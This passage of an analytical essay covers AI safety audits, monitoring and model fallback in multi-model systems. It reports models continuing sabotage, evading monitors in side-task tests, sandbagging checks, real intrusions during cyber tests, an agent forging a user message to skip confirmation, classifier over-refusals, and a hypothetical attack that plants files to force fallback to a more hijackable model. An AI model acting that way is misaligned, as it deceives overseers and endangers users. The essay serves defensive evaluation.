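Opus 5 continued in only two of 1,482 samples. Mythos 5 was 17 times as likely to continue as the weaker Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had found the two roughly comparable overall. A builder who looked only at the overall comparison would have missed this difference, which matters in a system of several models because one model often takes over half-finished work from another that may have been hijacked.

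The institute says its results have "substantial limitations". Its scenarios cover only part of research sabotage and no other way a model could cause harm. All the models could tell the tests from real use when asked to. It is unclear how far a model can act on a suspicion that it is being tested without mentioning that suspicion, so the institute "cannot be confident that good performance on our evaluation is representative of deployment behavior".

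### Tests that a model can recognize

The institute measured how well models recognize a test by asking them to tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions of it, shown in pairs. Guessing would be right half the time. Opus 5 was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5, 86 percent for Opus 4.8 and 72 percent for Opus 4.7.

A model at work sees only one situation at a time, which makes the judgment harder. In the standard statistical model of such judgments, an accuracy of *p* on pairs corresponds to an accuracy on single items of

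Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 88 percent for Opus 5 and 66 percent for Opus 4.7.

Suppose both models would misbehave at 10 percent of real opportunities but behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test. An audit would then find misconduct in 1.2 percent of cases for Opus 5 and 3.4 percent for Opus 4.7. The two models would be equally dangerous in use, but the more capable one would look almost three times as safe. A good audit result therefore becomes weaker evidence of safety as models become more capable.

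The institute's results suggest that recognizing tests doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Mythos 5 was slightly better than Opus 4.8 at spotting tests, yet it continued the sabotage far more often. Opus 5 continued about one-sixth as often as Opus 4.7, a bigger gap than the illustration would produce. Opus 5 may really behave better, though by less than the measured gap.

A model's writing is a poor guide to whether it suspects a test. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8 percent of the institute's unprompted tests and in 2.8 percent of the tests with sabotage already under way. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, an early version of Opus 5 was checking expense claims and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges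 and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the description "the grader likely won't care", though nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report included the double-counted total but didn't note the overlap.

Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. According to Anthropic, the same tool found cases in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 seemed to regard its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. An audit can therefore also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested in Opus 4.7, deception increased only modestly.

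Weaker models recognize tests too. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was much more likely than earlier models to say it suspected it was being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, recognizing tests has had only modest effects on its behavior.

### What weakness still guarantees

Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 in the audit, but there is less reason to fear that it could hide bad behavior. Anthropic tests this by telling a model to complete an ordinary task, such as repairing a server, and a harmful side task, such as copying out a password, without a monitor noticing. The model succeeds only if it finishes the side task and keeps the monitor's suspicion below a threshold.

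Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's success rates in these tests as near zero. Opus 5 succeeded about 4 to 5 percent of the time on one benchmark, SHADE-Arena, and less than 1 percent on another, LinuxArena. Anthropic notes that Opus 5 completed more side tasks on LinuxArena than recent Opus models did, but that the monitor caught nearly all of them. In September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 16 to 17 percent of the time on SHADE-Arena when the monitor could read its reasoning, and about 25 percent when it couldn't.

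Opus 5 has the better record of conduct, but Sonnet 5 is less able to misbehave without a monitor noticing. In the mail assistant, Sonnet 5 might therefore be the safer model for sending messages if a capable checker reads every one, while Opus 5 might be safer if nobody checks them. The near-zero rates apply only when a monitor is in place.

Such rates also depend on how hard testers search for effective prompts, so a near-zero rate with an ordinary prompt may mean only that nobody had found a better prompt. By September, Anthropic had begun to search automatically for the prompts that made each model best at hiding its side task. It had also switched to a stronger monitor, so the September rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

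A more basic problem with the inability argument is that a model that deliberately does badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, gets the same score as one that can't do better. If the builder treats that score as proof of harmlessness, the model gains access because it hid its ability. The argument fails for the models that are most important to exclude, since a model that can fake weakness convincingly already has some of the skill at deception that the test was supposed to rule out.

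Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in 850 records of Opus 5 and earlier versions of it taking tests of dangerous abilities. A grader model marked 18 as at least slightly suspicious or strange. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to get a higher score but decided not to use it because that would be cheating. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have changed the results. It also found none when it ran the same check on 800 records from Mythos 5.1.

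This is mildly reassuring, but the check mostly catches a model that leaves signs of its intention. A model that quietly gave wrong answers would look incompetent. The quiz in *untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* partly addresses this problem because evaluators first train the model on the questions, which makes ignorance harder to fake.

The strongest models no longer seem to need to write out their reasoning in order to deceive. With its best prompt, Mythos 5.1 hid its side tasks about equally well with thinking off and with thinking at maximum effort. A builder who relies on a weak model being unable to deceive has to check that it can't do so without written reasoning either. Anthropic rates the alignment risk from Sonnet 5 as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

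### Incidents that the audits missed

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but they did not try to hide what they did.

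In these incidents, the models were less careful because they mistook situations where their actions had real effects for tests. Auditors usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will recognize a test and behave well because of it.

Outside evaluators caught the incidents, as Anthropic acknowledges, and its own evaluations did not. The company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. It also added three measures to its audit:

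- attempts to get out of an isolated test environment
- seriously harmful actions after the model has concluded that its situation isn't real
- reasoning skewed toward a conclusion that suits the task

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did about equally well on these measures, and Mythos 5.1 did better than both Mythos 5 and the weaker Sonnet 5. So the results again gave no reason to trust the weaker model more. But Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so it would be less likely to succeed if it tried to break into a system. In such incidents, a model's lack of skill may protect outsiders more than its audit record does.

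In a milder case, a test let the model send code to a compiler outside its isolated environment. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The outside tester then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Opus 5 took the test only after the tester had fixed the flaw, so its clean record there is not evidence of which model is more trustworthy.

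Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in its audit, including unrealistic scenarios, very long tasks, languages other than English and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. The most important for a system with several models is that the investigator plays all the other agents, which may not reproduce how real agents interact. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of its Opus 5 assessment and published Mythos 5's objection that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents. Early measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims to users without verifying them.

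Monitoring of real work inside the company shows why this gap matters. A user told Fable 5.1 to post a code review, and it passed the job to a second agent, which refused to act without orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent with a message written as if it came from the user, telling the agent not to ask for confirmation again. Auto mode blocked the command. If the mail assistant's planner did this to its sender, the sender could not detect the forgery from the message alone. Ordinary code would have to record which instructions came from the user.

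### Setting a trust level from an audit

An audit is most useful for comparing one developer's models for a particular role. The table matches some of Anthropic's measures to the mail assistant's roles and compares Anthropic's two best-behaved models as of September.

| Role | Relevant measure | Mythos 5.1 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Misrepresents the contents of what it has read | Better |
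| Planner | Ignores explicit constraints | Better |
| Sender | Acts without a required human approval | Slightly worse |
| Checker | Accepts claims of permission that it can't verify | Worse |

On this evidence, a builder might choose Mythos 5.1 as the planner and Opus 5 as the sender, although Opus 5 has the better overall score. The model used as the reader needs a hijacking test in addition to the audit. If the product can switch to another model during a task, that model needs an audit too.

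A bad result should count for more than a good one. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 13.6 percent of cases even though it was being observed and could probably have recognized the test, which is reason enough to keep it away from unsupervised research. Opus 5's rate of 0.1 percent does less to justify trusting it, because a model that behaves well only when watched could produce the same figure.

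Audits are also too small to establish that misconduct is very rare. A model with no incidents in 3,200 independent investigations could still misbehave about once in 1,100 similar situations. Those situations are more tempting than ordinary work, so the rate in use should be lower, but the audit can't show how much lower. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the internal outputs it monitored. That figure is too imprecise to settle the invented drafting example, which depended on a rate of one in 250,000, and it leaves out whatever the monitor missed.

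Builders also have to review the trust level at every upgrade. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 1.7 percent of cases, but a builder who replaced it with Mythos 5 would have had a model that did so eight times as often.

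## What deployed systems do

Attack tests and audits can help a builder decide how far to trust a model, but cost influences the coding agents whose source code is public more. *Inside the Scaffold*, the study that found only one component using another model for safety, covers 13 open-source agents. Benjamin Rombaut read one fixed version of each and compared them on 12 features, such as how the agent picks its next step, how it isolates the commands it runs and which model does which job. He used language models to navigate the code, checked their observations against the source, and tied each finding to a file and line so others can check it. The sample leaves out Claude Code, Cursor and other products whose code isn't public, so it doesn't represent the whole market.

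### How coding agents divide the work

The agents mostly give routine work to cheap models and reasoning to expensive ones. Aider uses a cheaper model to summarize the conversation and describe code changes. Prometheus uses its base model to search the project and run tests, and its advanced model to analyze the problem and edit the code. This split slightly resembles the dual-LLM pattern because the cheaper model reads much of the outside text, but it protects the planner only if something limits what the cheaper model can pass on. Splitting the work to save money gives no reason to expect such a limit.

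Cline comes closer to letting users assign roles by trust, since they can choose one model for planning and another for acting. But the model itself switches between the two modes by calling a tool, so the split may not confine a hijacked planner.

The exception is Guardian, a component of OpenAI's Codex CLI that does roughly the same job as auto mode in Claude Code. Guardian is a separate model, GPT-5.4 in the version Rombaut read. It scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks any call above 80. Codex CLI also has the operating system restrict the agent's access to files and the network, and these restrictions still apply to a dangerous command that Guardian lets through with a score of 70.

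Rombaut didn't test how well any of the agents work, so the study is not evidence that Guardian's scores are accurate. The threshold also has no fixed meaning, because another model might score the same command at 60 or 85. If OpenAI replaced the model behind Guardian and kept the threshold at 80, the agent's safety policy would change without anyone editing it.

The other agents rely on barriers that don't depend on a second model's judgment. Five run every command inside a container, a closed-off environment on the computer. Others use permission rules or ask the user. These measures reduce the damage a role's permissions allow (*D* in the loss formula), whichever model fills the role.

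### Advice about models that read strangers' text

OpenClaw is a program that connects a language model to a person's chats, mail and files. Its documentation page *Prompt injection* recommends the latest and best model for any agent that can run tools or reach files and networks. The page advises against older, weaker or smaller models for agents with tools and for "untrusted inboxes". Small models are usually fine for a chat-only assistant that has no tools and receives only trusted input.

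OpenClaw supports this advice with the public competition against 13 models. The results are reasonable evidence for preferring a developer's stronger model, but resistance to injections varied more between developers than within the Claude family, and some cheap models have since resisted injections well. A user who follows the advice by buying any developer's most expensive model might get one that is easier to hijack than another developer's budget model.

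The same page recommends having a separate agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, summarize untrusted material for the main agent. As in the invented mail example, this makes the choice of reader less important. But OpenClaw's version is looser than the dual-LLM pattern because the main agent reads the summary, which can still contain an injection.

OpenClaw warns that giving each Gmail message its own session doesn't remove the agent's tools, and that by default any agent can message any other. If a user sets up a reader without changing those settings, a hijacked reader could message every other agent. OpenClaw therefore treats the choice of model as an easy first layer of defense and tells users to keep sandboxes, approvals and tool restrictions as well.

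### Fallback in Claude models

Some products can switch models mid-task. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which went only to vetted organizations, but adds extra classifiers and a fallback to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how the switch works in the company's apps.

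1. Classifiers, which are separate and smaller AI systems, check every request. They also check everything else the model reads, including files, web results, saved memories and material from connected services.
2. If a classifier flags something, it stops Fable 5 from answering. This can happen before the answer starts or partway through.
3. The app runs the request again on a weaker Opus model in the same conversation.
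4. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
5. The conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. If the flagged text is still in the conversation, switching back may trigger another fallback.

The Opus model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface (API) get a refusal by default and have to set up fallback themselves.

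Anthropic has since added fallback to newer Opus models, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for those models. The table shows where a flagged request goes.

| Subject of the request | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both beneficial and harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
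| A narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Distillation, or extracting the model's abilities or reasoning to copy it | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. That average doesn't predict the rate for a particular job. In Anthropic's September injection tests, for example, the fallback rate for Fable 5.1 was 23 percent.

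Biologists had the most trouble, because Anthropic had initially blocked almost all biology questions to release the model sooner. In August the company rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now answer everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no miss rate for comparison with the old one.

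### The hidden restrictions at launch

Fable 5 also came with a restriction, invisible to users, on requests for help with building frontier language models. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests rather than fall back to another model. It could do this, for example, by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

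Researchers found the paragraph in the 319-page document within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else.

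Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and Anthropic's system card now describes this behavior. The restriction remains, but it is no longer secret. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction too.

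The company said it kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one, an explanation Willison quotes in full. An attacker can learn from each notice which wording triggers the classifier, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. A hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly and cause fewer false positives.

A false positive does more harm when nobody can see it. An engineer who gets a notice can reword the request, report the error or use another model. Without the notice, the engineer sees only a poor answer and may blame the model or the question. In a system of several models, the weakened answer would pass to the next component as if it were Fable 5's best work. A builder who had tested Fable 5 as a planner also could not tell that the test results no longer applied to some tasks.

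### Handing requests to a less aligned model

Visible fallback raises a different problem, because the weaker model may also behave worse. In July 2026, Anthropic audited Opus 5 with its classifiers able to block a conversation or pass a request to Opus 4.8. In about 1,000 investigations per model, the full system did worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures, including willingness to help with cyberattacks, though it still did better on that measure than earlier models. Opus 4.8 had behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 in the ordinary audit, and fallback sends it the requests where behavior matters most.

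Anthropic nevertheless considers the full system safer than Opus 5 alone. Opus 4.8 may be slightly more willing to help with something harmful, but its help is less useful. Anthropic also says that when scores are this low, the measures mostly reflect willingness to help, not how much a malicious user would gain.

For misuse, the argument is plausible. The expected harm from a malicious request is roughly

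chance that the model complies × harm its help makes possible

Suppose Opus 5 complies with 1 percent of malicious requests and Opus 4.8 with 2 percent (these numbers are invented). Falling back from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 then reduces the expected harm if help from Opus 4.8 can do less than half as much damage as help from Opus 5.

A simpler reason to accept fallback, regardless of those numbers, is that a malicious user can select Opus 4.8 from the start, so being sent there offers little new. One exception is a block that comes partway through an answer. With the fallback that developers can switch on in the API, Opus 4.8 continues from the text Fable 5 has already written, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). If the classifier reacts late, the weaker model might be able to finish a plan that it could not have started.

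How much protection comes from switching to a weaker model depends on the subject. Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, and Opus 4.8 is weaker still, so the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 removes a good deal of cyber ability. The effect is less clear in biology, where Fable 5 falls back to Opus 5. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on its automated biology and chemistry tests, and slightly better on some. The company had other evidence that Mythos 5 is still the stronger model, and it considers Opus 5 less capable of long, original research. Fallback may therefore take little away from someone with a short question but much more from someone running a months-long project.

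All of this also assumes that the classifier catches the request. A malicious request that it misses goes to the strongest model. Anthropic reports that more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test.

Fallback, which passes flagged requests to a weaker model, is a compromise between preventing misuse and helping legitimate users. Refusing every flagged request would prevent more misuse, but many of these requests are harmless, and a chemistry student is better off with an answer from Opus than with none.

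The company's argument mostly fails for hijacking, because Opus 4.8 can forward a stolen login code just as well as Opus 5. Opus 4.8 is also easier to hijack. In Anthropic's July coding tests, attacks succeeded 7.03 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.56 percent against Opus 5.

An attacker might even be able to cause the switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, and Anthropic confirms that content the user didn't type can trigger a fallback. A stranger could plant some exploit code in a file, along with an instruction meant for the weaker model. If *f* is the share of hostile files that trigger the switch, the overall hijacking rate is

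(1 − *f*) × strong model's rate + *f* × weak model's rate

At *f* = 0.5, the two coding rates above give 3.8 percent, nearly seven times the rate for Opus 5 alone. At *f* = 1, Opus 4.8 is in effect reading the hostile files, even though the tests that led the builder to choose Opus 5 were accurate. The conversation then stays on the weaker model, so one planted file could also affect how the system handles later ones.

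Nobody has shown that this attack works in practice. In Anthropic's September tests, attacks succeeded too rarely to show whether a switch to Opus 4.8 made hijacking easier. Recorded attacks are also weak evidence of what an attacker who plans for the switch could do. Other safeguards would help too. With auto mode on, the difference between the two Opus models in the browser almost disappeared.

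A builder can prevent this attack by treating a switch between models as a change of trust level. When the model changes, ordinary code could block the assistant from sending mail or running commands until the user approves. The builder could also turn off automatic switching, so that flagged text pauses the task. A stranger could then stop the assistant's work by planting such text, but that is usually less harmful than the assistant acting on the stranger's instructions. Anthropic notes that some of its interfaces don't let users configure fallback.

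The effect of fallback on misconduct depends on which two models are involved. Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 might reduce one kind of misconduct, since Opus 4.8 was far less likely than Mythos 5 to continue sabotage already under way.

### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI used a similar method for cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released the model in February 2026 with automated monitoring and a trusted-access program.

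According to the developer's guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), the model in Codex was trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Classifiers monitored the rest of the conversation, and when they detected a high risk, the system sent the whole request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. The user saw a notice and could report a mistake.

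As with Claude, sending a request to a weaker model makes sense when the danger is giving the user too much expert help. It doesn't make the agent harder to hijack, so a builder would have to test GPT-5.2's resistance to prompt injection separately.

Other risks call for switching to a stronger model. If someone using the mail assistant seems to be in serious distress, the main danger is a clumsy or thoughtless answer. A stronger model with better judgment would be safer, provided that tests confirm it handles such conversations better. A safety router's classifier therefore has to identify the kind of risk as well as its size.

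### What misrouting costs

False positives are the most visible drawback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects reports from organizations that tried to test Fable 5 around its launch. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, about 8 percent of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, and its classifiers flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Vals AI, another testing company, found that almost all biology and cybersecurity questions led to refusals.

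This made the scores hard to interpret. Vals AI published one set that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

| Test | With answers from Opus 4.8 | With refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index hardly changed, but on the science questions Fable 5 dropped from second place to ninety-fourth. Judging by these figures, about 40 percent of the correct science answers in the higher score came from Opus 4.8. A builder who chose Fable 5 as a science assistant because of that score would be relying heavily on the older model. The lower score shows what a developer gets from Fable 5 without fallback, but it is no better as a measure of ability, since Fable 5 might have answered many of the blocked questions correctly.

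Some runs on Agents' Last Exam changed models midway. When Fable 5 worked alone, it passed 22.8 percent of its tasks, compared with 17.6 percent when Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The switch may not explain the whole difference, because the classifiers determined which tasks changed models, and those tasks may have been harder. The testers had to search the logs to find the switches, since Claude Code recorded them separately from the answers.

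Developers can run into the same problem in their own products. Bricken and colleagues explain that the API marks the point in a response where the model changes. But once a conversation has moved to Opus 4.8, later requests go there directly, and those answers aren't marked. The usage record reliably shows which model answered. If an application runs several agents, only the one whose request the classifier blocked changes models. A planner might therefore still run on Fable 5 while its sender has moved to Opus 4.8, and a developer who logs only the requested model would miss this.

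Schmalbach proposes that providers attach a "route receipt" to every answer, recording which model the user requested, which one answered, whether a fallback or safety rule was involved, and which details the provider left out. Schmalbach surveyed documentation from eight platforms in April 2026 and found parts of such a record, but no complete one that a user could take with the answer. Anthropic's later labels and usage records supply some of the missing parts. In a system that assigns roles by trust, the receipt would also have to reach the code that grants permissions, because a log read the next day can't stop a message from being sent.

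Misrouting can also cost money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for the input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. It later began to charge for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic says these categories have the fewest false positives, but a researcher still has to pay if the classifier blocks a harmless request in one of them.

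### Giving the stronger model only to vetted users

A developer can also control access to the stronger model's full abilities by vetting users instead of checking each request. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a program it runs with the US government. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported at the time that the company planned to give more vetted users access but had no clear timeline.

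Anthropic now runs two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Vetted organizations don't always get the newest model. Those in the cybersecurity program can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions but, according to Anthropic, not Opus 5.5. The company also considers "account trust signals" as it refines the Opus classifiers, so a user's record can matter even without formal vetting.

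OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a framework based on identity and trust, which began as a pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex. The program later covered GPT-5.5 for verified defenders, with limits on requests that could enable real harm. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, access depends on the approved organization and project, so users can't access a model just by knowing its name.

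Classifiers can't tell a defender from an attacker when both send exactly the same request, but vetting may, because it takes into account who is asking. For example, a security team testing its own server and a thief both need a working exploit. But people without an established organization behind them may find it harder to qualify, even if their reasons are good. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher whom Goldman quotes, argued that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows scientific progress.

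Vetting the user also does not protect the model from malicious text written by other people. A security analyst's agent may read malicious software, phishing messages and attackers' notes, any of which could contain an injection. If one succeeds, the attacker gains control of a model with fewer safeguards and may be able to use its full cyber skill. The hijack could therefore do more damage than a hijack of the public version.

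Vetting users does not prevent misconduct by the model either. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository during a test that Anthropic itself was running. The OpenAI documentation treats approving the user and controlling the agent as separate jobs. It advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cyber actions to check every proposed tool call against the approved scope of the work, have a person decide on unclear or high-risk calls, and block the action if no review is available.
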